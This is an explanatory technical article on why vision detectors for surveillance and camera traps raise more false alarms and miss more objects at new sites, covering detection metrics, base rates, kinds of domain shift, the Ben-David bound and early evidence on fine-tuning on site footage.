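# Why vision detectors fail at new sites, and how on-site adaptation reduces false alarms and missed detections

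## How a camera detector raises an alarm and how its errors are counted

A vision detector is a program that finds chosen kinds of object, such as people, weapons or smoke, in camera images. It draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object and attaches a class name and a score between 0 and 1. Developers train it on images in which people have drawn the correct boxes. Customers then connect it to the cameras at a site. Here, a site means a fixed set of cameras, their surroundings, and the people and objects that appear there. The system raises an alarm when one of the chosen objects seems to be in view.

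A false alarm is an alarm raised when no target object or event is present. A missed detection is a target object or event that is in view but raises no alarm. Both errors often become more frequent when a detector moves to a site that wasn't in its training footage, and operators try to reduce them by adapting the detector, or the settings around it, to that site. Checking whether an adaptation has helped requires counting the errors. Researchers mostly count them on collections of labelled images, while site staff see them as alarms per day, and the two counts can differ widely.

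### From a frame to an alarm

A video camera delivers a series of still images, or frames, and most detectors process each frame on its own. The YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of neural networks is the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry, according to Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (*Ultralytics YOLO26*, 2026), who build one of its current versions. In their design, the first block of layers, the backbone, turns the pixels into features, which are grids of numbers that respond to edges, textures and larger shapes. The neck combines coarse and fine grids so that the network can find both large and small objects. The head then predicts a box and a set of class scores at every grid cell. For an image of 640 by 640 pixels, the grids have 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, so the head produces 8,400 candidate boxes. It produces the same number for an empty corridor, and any of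 them could become a false detection.

Faster R-CNN, an older network that researchers still use as a baseline, works in two stages. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a shared backbone computes the features, a region proposal network picks out places that may hold an object, and a second stage classifies the best proposals and corrects their boxes. For detectors that predict on a grid, the same book defines the score as the probability of the class given that an object is present, times the probability that an object is present, times a measure of how well the box fits. With values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75, the score is 0.54. The true box is unknown while a camera is running, so the network has to use a learned estimate of the fit.

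Several neighbouring cells usually respond to the same object, producing duplicate boxes. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes these duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of that class that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. YOLO26 can also run without NMS. Its default head is trained to output one box per object, with at most 300 boxes per image, though Jocher and colleagues report that the head with NMS is typically slightly more accurate.

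A detection then counts only if its score is above a threshold, which the software vendor often sets. The ABC 17 News opinion piece *I study school shootings* gives the example of an umbrella that scores 90% and a handgun, partly hidden by clothing, that scores 60%. A threshold of 70% would produce a false alarm for the umbrella and miss the gun. Lowering it to 50% would catch the gun but still produce the false alarm. No threshold can separate the two correctly, because the detector scored the umbrella higher than the gun.

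An alarm rule uses all the boxes in a frame to decide whether to raise an alarm. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) compared three rules. The standard rule takes the highest box score in the image. The "noisy-OR" rule combines the three highest-scoring boxes, so that several weak boxes can together raise an alarm. It subtracts each score from 1, multiplies the results, and subtracts the product from 1. The third rule takes the highest score but ignores boxes that cover less than 0.1% of the image. If a frame has boxes with scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the standard rule gives 0.4 and noisy-OR gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66, so at a threshold of 0.5 only noisy-OR raises an alarm. *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning* (2017) proposed a rule for video that waits for detections in several successive frames.

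In many systems, a person reviews the alarm before anyone responds. According to Education Week (2025), trained reviewers at VOLT, which sells detection software to schools, watch a few seconds of video from before and after the flagged moment and decide whether to alert school officials or the authorities. A reviewer can stop a false alarm but can also dismiss a real event. To interpret a false-alarm rate, readers therefore need to know whether it counts the detector's boxes, alarms on the reviewer's screen or calls to the police.

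### Precision, recall and average precision

A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled images on which researchers compare a detector's boxes with boxes drawn by people. They measure how well two boxes match by intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, a person's true box might be 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the predicted box the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 200 = 16,000 square pixels and together cover 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67. With an error of 40 pixels, the IoU falls to 12,000 / 28,000 = 0.43.

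*A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (Asad, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes a common matching procedure. The procedure sorts the predicted boxes by score and pairs each one with the best-matching true box that is still unpaired. A pair with an IoU of at least 0.5 is a true positive (TP). A predicted box without such a match is a false positive (FP), and a true box without one is a false negative (FN). The box that lies 40 pixels off therefore counts as both a false positive and a false negative, although a guard looking at the screen would see the person well enough.

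Precision is the share of detections that are correct, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, TP / (TP + FN), and the miss rate is one minus recall. Suppose a test set shows four people and a detector outputs six boxes. For each box, the table gives the precision and recall when the threshold is just below that box's score.

| Score of the box | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
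|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | no | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.80 | yes | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.30 | yes | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/4 = 1.00 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector's precision and recall are both 0.75. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises recall to 1 and lowers precision to 0.67. The precision-recall curve plots these pairs for every threshold.

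Average precision (AP) summarizes the curve in one number. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) gives the formula AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ, where Pₙ and Rₙ are precision and recall at the n-th threshold. The formula weights each precision by the recall gained at that step. In the example, recall rises four times, by 0.25 each time, so AP is 0.25 × (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0.67) = 0.77. Many benchmarks first smooth the curve by replacing each precision with the highest value at that or any greater recall, which raises AP in the example to 0.79.

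The mean of the average precision over all classes is called mAP. The older PASCAL VOC benchmark uses an IoU limit of 0.5, whereas COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, averages mAP over limits from 0.5 to 0.95, which rewards tightly fitting boxes. The five sizes of YOLO26 score between 40.9 and 57.5 out of 100 on COCO.

### What average precision leaves out

AP lets researchers compare detectors without first agreeing on a threshold. However, a site runs at one threshold, and AP does not show which one to choose. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) also objects that AP depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Halving all six scores in the table above keeps their order and leaves AP at 0.77, but no box then passes a threshold of 0.5, so recall falls to zero.

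Real detectors show the same gap. In the apple benchmark, RT-DETR-L, a transformer-based detector, reached an mAP of 0.95 at an IoU limit of 0.5. When Asad and colleagues accepted every box with a score of at least 0.05, its recall was 0.97 but its precision was only 0.22, or more than three false boxes for each correct one. Few sites would use so low a threshold, so this precision does not predict the false alarms a site would see, but it shows that a detector with an excellent AP can perform very badly at a particular threshold. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) constructs a more extreme case, in which every correct box has a score of 100% and all the duplicates around it have 90%. The mAP is perfect because every false box ranks below all the correct ones, where recall is already complete.

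AP can also understate how well a detector works as an alarm. Sandireddy tested two small fire and smoke detectors on D-Fire, a public image set, and found an mAP of about 0.75 for each. When he scored them only on whether each image should raise an alarm, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) was at least 0.99 for both. AUC is the probability that a random image with fire or smoke scores higher than a random image without either. A misplaced box or a missed second flame lowers mAP but does not change whether the alarm is raised.

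But AUC also covers all thresholds at once, while a detector's error rates depend on the threshold chosen. With the highest-score rule and a threshold of 0.5, one of Sandireddy's detectors missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 reduced the misses to 4.3% and 2.3% but raised false alarms from under 1% of the empty images to between 2% and 3%. Sandireddy also used labelled images to set thresholds that met a chosen miss rate. Limiting misses to 5% produced false alarms on 1.2 to 3.0% of the empty images, depending on detector and rule, and limiting them to 1% produced false alarms on 6.7 to 21.9%. Some of the missed images had a score of 0.00, which means the detector had proposed no box at all, so no usable threshold could have recovered them.

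Benchmark results also call for caution because most benchmark images contain objects to detect. Only 16 of the 1,838 images in the apple set show no apple. *OD-VIRAT* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2025) uses real surveillance video, but it selects videos in which labelled objects appear, and its larger set has 8.7 million boxes in 599,996 images, about 14.5 per image. In contrast, almost every frame from a camera that watches for guns or smoke contains neither. This difference strongly affects precision, because an empty frame can add a false positive but never a true one.

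### False alarms per camera-day and the base rate

For a site the natural unit is the camera-day, one camera running for one day. At 5 frames a second a camera yields 5 × 86,400 = 432,000 frames a day. Suppose that the detector wrongly reports an object in only 1 of every 100,000 empty frames. That gives about 4.3 false detections per camera-day. In 2023 the schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, were bringing their total to 7,000 cameras on 180 campuses, all to be connected to gun-detection software, according to Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023). Over that many cameras the assumed rate would produce about 30,000 false detections a day. The rate is an illustration and not a measurement of that system, but it is a demanding one. Sandireddy's detectors, at a threshold of 0.5 and with the highest-score rule, gave false alarms on 0.7% and 0.9% of empty images, hundreds of times as often.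 (The empty images in D-Fire often show scenes that resemble fire or smoke, so ordinary footage would probably give a lower rate.)

These are detections rather than separate alarms, because consecutive frames are not independent. A shadow that looks like a gun for one minute can produce up to 300 false detections, as many as one camera would produce in about 69 days at the assumed average rate. If the software merges them, the reviewer sees one alarm. The same false-positive rate per frame can therefore interrupt the reviewer several times a day or once every few weeks, depending on how the errors cluster and how the software groups them.

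Suppose grouping turns every 100 false detections into one alarm, leaving the 7,000 cameras with about 300 false alarms a day. Suppose also that a real gun comes into view once every 100 days and the system detects 95% of such events. Over 100 days there are about 30,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 real ones, so roughly 1 alarm in 32,000 is real. Perfect recall would improve this only to 1 in 30,000. Cutting false alarms to a thousandth of their number would raise the share of real alarms to about 3%. The share is also much higher where real events are more frequent. A yard with two intruders a week, one false alarm a day and the same recall would average 1.9 real alarms out of 8.9 a week, or 21%.

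Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), worked out the general relation for software that looks for attacks on computers. If p is the share of cases that are real, r the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real as

rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

Axelsson assumed a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to real attacks, so p is 0.00002. Even with perfect detection, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means that only 66% of alarms are true. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 instead reduces it to about 2%. When p is this small, the share of true alarms depends mostly on f. Axelsson also cites research on operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggests that most people have stopped trusting a warning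 device by the time half of its alarms are false. That evidence applies to full-time alarm reviewers only by analogy.

Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes long recordings. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026), which describes software that detects when someone covers or tampers with a camera, reports no false alarms in 9.09 camera-hours of public video. If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate, observing none in time T means, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/T. For this test, that bound is 0.33 per camera-hour, or 7.9 per camera-day. A rate at that bound would produce about 55,000 false alarms a day across 7,000 cameras.

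Missed detections are harder to count in operation. Staff see every false alarm that reaches them, but they learn of a miss only if someone reports the event by another route. The miss rate also depends on whether it is measured per frame or per event. A person who crosses the view in four seconds appears in 20 frames, and if a single detection is enough for an alarm, a detector that fails in half of those frames may still catch the event. Benchmarks usually report recall per frame, which can therefore understate recall per event. Requiring several successive detections for an alarm narrows or reverses the difference.

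All these figures depend on both the detector and the footage. The source is the data developers trained the detector on, and the target is the data from the site where it runs. Domain shift is a difference between the two in the distribution of images, objects or labels. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) measured its effect on anomaly detectors, which draw no boxes and only flag frames that look unlike normal footage. Their AUC averaged 0.704 on footage from the dataset that had supplied the normal examples and 0.499, no better than chance, on other datasets. With thresholds that caught 90% of the anomalous frames, the median number of false-alarm frames per hour, at 10 frames a second, was 26,406 on the same dataset and 32,456 on the others.

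## Why errors rise when the site changes

When an installer connects a detector to a new camera, the network stays the same and the data change. Let x be an image and y its correct labels, meaning the full set of boxes and classes that an annotator should draw on it. The source is then a probability distribution P(x, y) over images together with their labels, and the target is a different distribution. Two ways of splitting it help to locate the difference:

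P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

P(x) describes which images the camera produces, and P(y | x) describes which labels are correct for a given image. P(y) describes how often each kind of object appears, and P(x | y) describes what images containing it look like. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026) sorts the causes of domain shift along these lines, into changes in image appearance, context, object frequency and annotation. It also lists as a cause the failure of the network's internal features to separate objects from background, though this looks more like an effect of the other changes than a property of a site. Moving to a new site usually changes several parts of P(x, y) at once, and changes in different parts tend to produce different errors.

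### Image shift

Image shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, is a change in the distribution of images, P(x), while the probability of each label given the image, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, fog changes the pixels in an image of a person, but the correct label is still "person". A perfect model of P(y | x) would cope with this change, but a trained network approximates P(y | x) only for the kinds of image in its source data, so its scores for other kinds are extrapolations.

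Much of the difference between images from two sites comes from the cameras. A wide-angle lens bends upright figures near the edge of the frame. A camera on a six-metre pole shows heads and shoulders where the training footage showed whole bodies. At night, infrared lighting produces images without colour and leaves distant people dark. Video compression discards fine detail, so a handgun only a few pixels wide can lose its outline. Seasons have similar effects at a single site, as plants grow and the light changes. Each change weakens or distorts the features the detector uses to give an object a high score, so the usual error is a missed detection.

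In *RT-SDGOD*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of weather and light. They trained RF-DETR-L, a fast transformer-based detector, on 19,395 street images from clear days, then tested it without further training on other clear-day images and on images from four other conditions.

| Condition | Miss rate | mAP at an IoU limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, as in training | 8.6% | 68.6 |
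| Clear night | 11.9% | 56.4 |
| Rain at dusk | 16.9% | 52.6 |
| Rain at night | 26.7% | 33.5 |
| Fog by day | 28.6% | 48.2 |

The miss rate more than tripled in fog. It was slightly higher in fog than in rain at night, even though mAP was also much higher in fog. Ranking these two conditions by mAP would therefore put them in the wrong order for anyone worried about misses. The five test sets show different streets, so some of the differences may come from traffic and scenery rather than weather.

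Zhang and colleagues also added artificial disturbances to clear images and gradually increased their strength. Misses grew steadily, false positives fell slightly, and the detector rarely confused one class with another. To look for the reason, they covered or blurred the parts of an object that contributed most to its score. The score dropped sharply, but it hardly changed when they did the same to random regions of similar size. If most of a car's score comes from a wheel and a headlight, fog over those two parts can make the detector miss the whole car.

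Camera position can matter as much as weather. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026) reviews 201 studies of software for camera traps, the unattended cameras that biologists use to photograph wild animals. One system, which finds and identifies hibernating bats, was 99.3% accurate at the sites that supplied its training images. At new sites where the cameras were in similar positions, less than 3 metres away and at an angle below 45 degrees, accuracy was 96.7 to 98.2%. With other camera positions, it ranged from 17.8 to 90.8%.

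### Context shift

An object's context is everything else in the image, including the background and nearby objects, along with the object's size and position in the frame. If o is the object's appearance, c its context and y its class, a context shift changes P(c | y), the distribution of contexts in which each class appears, but can leave P(o | y) unchanged. For example, a forklift driver wears the same clothes in the warehouse and in the yard, but the background is different.

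Object size is the simplest case. In an undistorted image, a person's height in pixels equals the focal length in pixels times the person's real height, divided by their distance from the camera. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, someone 1.7 metres tall is 170 pixels high at 10 metres and about 43 pixels high at 40 metres. If the software shrinks the frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide before detection, the distant person is only about 14 pixels high. That is less than two cells of the finest grid described earlier, which has cells of 8 by 8 pixels, so the detector is likely to miss the person.

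Alsini describes a test in the Arctic tundra of MegaDetector, an openly available model, trained on camera-trap images from many places, that detects animals, people and vehicles. It correctly labelled about 95% of the images triggered by moving animals but only 56 to 62% of those taken at fixed intervals, in which many animals were far away. The smallest animals it found were 60 pixels in size, whereas human reviewers found animals of 4 pixels.

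Crowding causes more missed detections because of non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes. When two people in a queue stand close together, this step can delete one person's box as a duplicate of the other's. An alarm triggered by the presence of any person still goes off, but a head count will be too low.

Less obviously, background changes the score of an object that is itself perfectly visible. During training, an optimizer adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows with the errors in the boxes and scores. The loss does not distinguish evidence from the object from evidence in its surroundings. Each layer combines neighbouring values, so the features at one grid cell also respond to pixels well outside the object. If most people in the source images stand on pale pavement, then pavement around an upright shape helps to predict a person, and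 using it lowers the loss. If a person's own shape contributes 3 points to an average score of 4 and the pavement contributes 1, the same person scores 3 on a lawn.

Fixed cameras allow another shortcut. The same bush appears in thousands of source frames, nearly always without an object in front of it. Training can lower the network's score for that bush without making the network better at telling bushes from people in general. New frames from the same camera show the same bush, so a test on them finds few errors. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) attributes inflated test results for camera traps largely to such repeated backgrounds. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from nearly a decade of studies, in which the models tended to learn the cameras as much as the animals.

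Artificial images let researchers change an object's surroundings without changing the object. *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* (2022) used 6,000 images assembled from small pictures of clothing and accessories. Each image had a target, either a pullover or a shirt, in one quarter and other items in the rest, and the researchers varied how closely those items predicted the target. Detectors performed worse when the other items were unrelated to the target than when the background was plain black. Detectors that used features from the full image were more sensitive to such changes than those that used only features inside a cropped region. This sensitivity, an advantage in the usual context, becomes a disadvantage when the context changes.

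In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) ran a similar test with photographs. They placed single objects from COCO images on backgrounds from another collection and ran five detectors, including Faster R-CNN and a mid-sized YOLO26, at a threshold of 0.25. Misses per image rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, and false positives per image fell by 33% to 61%. Much of the damage did not show up in AP. For YOLO26, misses rose by 159%, while the paper's relative AP measure, on which 1 means no loss, was still 0.93. When the object stayed in its original scene, shrinking it raised misses by 106%, averaged over the five detectors, and rotating it raised them by 94%, while enlarging it reduced them by about 9%.

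Flaws in the cutting and pasting could account for some of the rise. However, Zlotnikov and colleagues found the same tendency in unaltered COCO photographs when they sorted the objects by how often each class occurs in that type of scene. Detectors did best with moderately typical scenes, though, and worse with both very unusual and very typical ones.

Most of the additional misses were not objects whose scores had slipped just below the threshold. The detectors had formed no valid candidate box for them at all. Deshmukh and colleagues explain why such losses are hard to repair later in the process. They split the output at the target site T into two steps,

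P_T(y | x) = ∫ P_T(y | b, x) P_T(b | x) db,

where b stands for the candidate boxes. The factor P_T(b | x) describes which candidates the network proposes for an image, and P_T(y | b, x) describes how it classifies and adjusts them. If the network rarely proposes a box on the real object, a better classifier cannot recover it, and neither can a lower threshold.

### How new backgrounds produce hard negatives

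*ContextShift* provides little evidence about false alarms, because Zlotnikov and colleagues used only backgrounds without detectable objects. Installers cannot choose backgrounds this way, and a camera may face a coat stand, a poster of a face or a row of bollards for years.

Any of these can become a hard negative, an image region that the detector scores highly even though it doesn't contain the target object. Training lowers the scores of background regions only if they appear in the source images or produce similar features. A person detector trained on thousands of images of empty office chairs gives those chairs low scores. If it has never seen a scarecrow, it may give one a high score because a scarecrow has a head, shoulders and an upright outline. Familiar surroundings can raise the score further. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025), citing earlier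 work, describes detectors that give high scores to absent objects in scenes where those objects usually appear, and that miss real objects on rare backgrounds.

*A Study on the Robustness of Object Detectors in Aqua-Farming*, by Biswas, Khairate and colleagues, reports an extreme example from a fish farm in Germany. They trained several networks on images from a camera above the fish tanks, then ran them on general photo collections. A version of YOLOv8l that also outlines each fish had an mAP of 0.92 on the farm's own test images, but its false-positive rate was 47.1% on PASCAL VOC, 55.8% on COCO and 59.1% on ImageNet. Biswas and colleagues suggest that leaves, water, rocks and similar textures produce features like those of real objects, but they did not test this separately. They also do not state whether the rates count images or boxes. A normal change of site should cause a smaller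 rise in errors, because most buildings differ from each other far less than a fish tank differs from photographs of kitchens and buses.

False positives rose here but fell in the experiments on weather and backgrounds, and differences in the training data probably explain much of the contrast. COCO contains many kinds of background, so training on it lowers the scores a detector gives to many things that are not objects, whereas the fish detector had learned from a narrow set of scenes. Fog and darkness also blur the background along with the objects, which removes look-alikes. False alarms are therefore most likely to increase at a site when the detector's training footage was narrow or when something in view closely resembles the target.

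### Changed object frequencies

A school entrance and a warehouse differ in how often people appear and in who those people are, so P(y) changes between them. If P(x | y) stays the same, so do recall and the false-positive rate at a given threshold, because each is measured within one class of images. Precision still falls where the objects are rarer, as Axelsson's formula shows.

The scores also stop being accurate probabilities when objects appear more or less often than before. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a detection is correct change in proportion to the odds that a region contains the object. Suppose a score of 0.5 meant a 50% chance of a person when 10% of the examined regions contained one. If only 1% do at the new site, the same score means a chance of about 8%.

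A detector's error rates also change when the mix of objects within a class changes. For example, a detector that finds 95% of adults and 70% of children would miss about 6% of people in source footage where 5% of the people are children. At a primary school where 80% of the people in view are children, it would miss 25%.

Some sites also contain kinds of object that the source lacked. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) lists previously unseen species and new backgrounds as reasons why accuracy can collapse in a new region. A security detector trained on images of guns but no power tools has the same problem with a cordless drill. It can only assign the drill to one of its existing classes or treat it as background, and choosing "gun" produces a false alarm.

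### Different labelling rules

The correct label can differ between sites even when the image is identical, which is a change in P(y | x). For example, source annotators may have labelled every visible handgun, while a courthouse does not want an alarm for its own guard's holstered weapon. When the detector flags that gun, as it was trained to, the courthouse counts a false alarm.

Differences in how datasets draw boxes can create errors that exist only in the scoring. Suppose a counter hides the lower 60% of a person whose full box would be 100 pixels wide and 200 high. A detector trained on boxes around visible parts draws a box 80 pixels high. If the site's annotators draw the full figure, the IoU is 0.4, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the detection counts as both a false positive and a miss. Class names can cause similar errors. Some street datasets separate "rider" from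 "person", so every cyclist counts as an error for a detector that has learned only "person".

Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, tried to separate the effect of class names from that of other differences between datasets. They trained Faster R-CNN in the same way on four datasets, two of everyday photographs (COCO and Objects365) and two of street scenes (Cityscapes and BDD100K), and tested each model on all four. A model scored between 0.198 and 0.402 AP (averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95) on the dataset that supplied its training images, and between 0.015 and 0.286 on the others, even though only classes shared by both datasets counted. The mean fell from 0.32 to 0.12, and four of the twelve transfers scored 0.025 or less. The paper's table and text disagree about which axis shows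 the training dataset and which shows the test dataset, so the results are evidence of the size of the loss but not of which direction of transfer is worse.

Chakraborty and colleagues then replaced each predicted class name with the name in the test dataset that a language-and-image model judged closest in meaning. This raised AP by only 0.012 to 0.036. However, another table in the paper lists gains of up to 0.25 for individual pairs, which the main grid does not support, so the finding that class names contribute little needs confirmation. The procedure also did not change the boxes, so it could not correct for differences in how annotators draw them.

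### How both errors rise at an unchanged threshold

A small model shows how these shifts affect an alarm. Suppose a detector gives each frame a single score, which can fall outside the range 0 to 1. At the source, scores for background frames follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1). Scores for frames with an object follow N(4, 1), and the threshold is 3. The detector gives a false positive when a background frame scores above 3, which is 3 standard deviations above the background mean and happens in 0.135% of background frames. It misses an object when the frame scores below 3, which is 1 standard deviation below the object mean and happens in 16% of frames with an object.

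At the new site, unfamiliar backgrounds raise the background mean to 0.5. Poorer light and the loss of the usual surroundings lower the object mean to 3. The threshold is now only 2.5 standard deviations above the background mean, so the false-positive rate is 0.62%. At 5 frames a second, false-positive frames increase from about 580 to about 2,700 per camera per day. The threshold also equals the object mean, so the detector misses objects in 50% of the frames that contain them. Both error rates have risen, although nobody has changed the network or its settings.

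The gap between the two means has shrunk from 4 standard deviations to 2.5, and resetting the threshold cannot restore it. Setting the threshold to 2 returns the miss rate to 16% but raises the false-positive rate to 6.7%.

Hard negatives can raise the false-positive rate without changing the average background score much. Suppose the source distributions still hold, except that 1% of background frames contain a particular reflection and have scores that follow N(3.5, 1). The detector wrongly reports 69% of those frames, which raises the overall false-positive rate to 0.83%, about six times the original. The mean background score moves only from 0 to 0.035, so an installer who checked the average at the new site would hardly notice a difference.

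The model shows how the errors arise, but its percentages are not forecasts for any site. Real scores do not follow two normal curves of equal width, and frames where the network proposes no box have no score to shift.

### The Ben-David bound on target error

Ben-David and colleagues, in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), proved an upper limit on the error of a classifier that moves from one distribution to another. For a classifier h that sorts inputs into two classes, the limit is

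ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

The left-hand side, ε_T(h), is the share of target inputs that h classifies wrongly. The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is the same share for source inputs. Developers can estimate it from labelled source images held out of training.

The second term measures how much the unlabelled source and target images differ, based on disagreements between classifiers in H, the family to which h belongs. Any two classifiers in H have a disagreement rate on source images and another on target images. The divergence d_HΔH is twice the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs in H, so it lies between 0 and 2. If two classifiers agree on every source image but disagree on 30% of the target images, we cannot use the source labels to choose between them, and the second term is at least 0.3.

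The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. It is small if one classifier could do well on both, but conflicting labelling rules make it large. For example, if source annotators label toy guns as guns and the site does not, any label a classifier gives a toy gun will be wrong either in the source data or at the site.

With a source error of 5%, a divergence of 0.2 and a λ of 2%, the target error can be at most 5% + 10% + 2% = 17%. With a divergence of 1.9, the limit is 102%, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 100% anyway.

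For an actual camera site the second outcome is much more likely. A large network can usually tell the images of two fixed cameras apart by their backgrounds alone. In a family of classifiers that flexible, some pair will agree on nearly all images from one camera and disagree on nearly all images from the other, which pushes the divergence towards 2 even if the detector works equally well at both places. Estimating the divergence from a limited number of images makes matters worse, because it adds a term of

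4 √((2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m).

Here m is the number of unlabelled images from each side, 1 − δ is the confidence level, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the family H can fit. If d is one million, which is modest for a modern network, and m is 100,000, this term alone is about 60, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

λ poses a different problem, since nobody can estimate it without labelled images from the site. Anyone who has those labels can measure the target error directly and no longer needs the bound. Even a tight bound would be of limited use for rare events, because ε_T combines false alarms and misses in one number. If a gun is visible in one frame in a million, a system that never raises an alarm has an error of 0.0001% and misses every gun.

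Deshmukh and colleagues add reasons why the result for classifiers does not apply to detectors. The theorem assumes one label per input, whereas a detector returns a set of boxes with classes and scores. AP depends on the ranking of all the boxes and does not break down into separate errors for each image. The later stage of a detector also works on boxes that the same network proposed, so its inputs change whenever the network changes, and its error depends on how many real objects those boxes cover. The bound is still useful for planning because it separates changes in P(x), which unlabelled images from a site can show, from changes in P(y | x), which only labels can show.

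### Losses at unseen camera locations

Video collections such as Scenes100, which researchers built to test adaptation, most closely resemble ordinary surveillance footage. Much of the evidence on how detectors without adaptation perform on fixed cameras comes from camera traps, since each one photographs the same background for weeks or months.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) introduced a widely known test of this kind in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. They used 57,868 images from 20 places in the American Southwest. They trained on ten of the places and tested on nine others, as well as on images taken at the training places on other days. The mAP of Faster R-CNN was about 77% at the training places and 70 to 71% at the new ones.

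The gap almost disappeared when Beery and colleagues judged each short burst of images by its most confident detection, which gave an mAP of 84 to 86% at both groups of places. An alarm that needs only one good frame per event may lose less accuracy at a new location than frame-by-frame results suggest. But at a recall of 95%, the same detectors had a precision of 1%, or about 99 false detections for each correct one.

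Moving to new places hurt species identification more than animal detection. A classifier given the whole image had an error rate of 19% at the training places and 41% at the new ones. When Beery and colleagues cropped the images to the animal, the error rates were 8% and 20%. Removing most of the background reduced errors in both groups, but the error rate still more than doubled at new places. The mix of species was similar in both groups, so changed species frequencies are an unlikely explanation. Adding images from the same cameras hardly helped. Using all the available training images instead of half raised accuracy at new places from 83.0% to 83.4%.

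Later results vary widely. In Alsini's review, 62% of the studies tested their software beyond its training data in some way, and the measured losses ranged from about six to nearly seventy percentage points, though the studies used different measures, so these figures are not directly comparable. One detector of insects in traps had 96% precision and 93% recall on its source dataset's test images, but 42% precision and 29% recall in another group's grassland traps. The researchers who ran the grassland test blamed a different mix of insects, plants growing into view and, in part, near-copies of training images in the original test, which had inflated the earlier scores.

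Evidence on the role of background is also mixed. In one of the reviewed surveys, a classifier given whole images from a habitat with a different level of disturbance had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 0.27. Cropping the images to the animals raised the score to 0.73. On the tropical island of Guam, however, having similar animals in the training data mattered more than having similar backgrounds. A model trained on African footage with tropical backgrounds correctly identified deer and pigs in only 39 to 67% of cases, while a model from temperate regions, whose training animals looked more like those on Guam, reached 78 to 84%.

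Broad training data often reduce the loss of accuracy at a new site. A system trained at a single forest site was 96% accurate there but only 47% accurate in semi-arid heathland, no better than guessing. At the same heathland sites, MegaDetector achieved a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.98. MegaDetector has an easier task, since it finds animals without sorting them into species, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

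Even so, MegaDetector failed on birds in time-lapse images from two lakes. With a threshold of 0.1, it found 55% of the birds at a precision of 2.5%, and the researchers went back to checking every image by hand. Its accuracy on images of people, the class that matters most to security users, also varied by site. It was 93.8% across three regions of Bavaria but ranged from 52% to 97.9% at individual sites within one region.

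## Fine-tuning on labelled footage from the site

Fine-tuning continues training an already trained detector on a smaller set of labelled images, in this case from the cameras it will use. It can address most of the shifts described above at once, because the new images contain the site's backgrounds, lighting and camera angles, and labellers can follow the site's rules about what should trigger an alarm.

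Burkard, Francazi and colleagues, in *Automated single species identification in camera trap images*, fine-tuned MegaDetector, the animal detector from the previous section, to find grey herons beside small streams in Switzerland, where they had 23 fixed cameras. They trained one version only on images from the camera with the most herons, called the home camera here, and another on images from all 23. The table gives the share of heron images each version missed and the share of heron-free images it wrongly flagged.

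| Detector | Missed, home camera | Wrongly flagged, home camera | Missed, other cameras | Wrongly flagged, other cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaDetector, unchanged | 21.0% | 16.2% | 43.2% | 9.9% |
| Fine-tuned on the home camera | 9.7% | 2.9% | 51.0% | 8.1% |
| Fine-tuned on all cameras | 10.5% | 5.8% | 22.7% | 2.3% |

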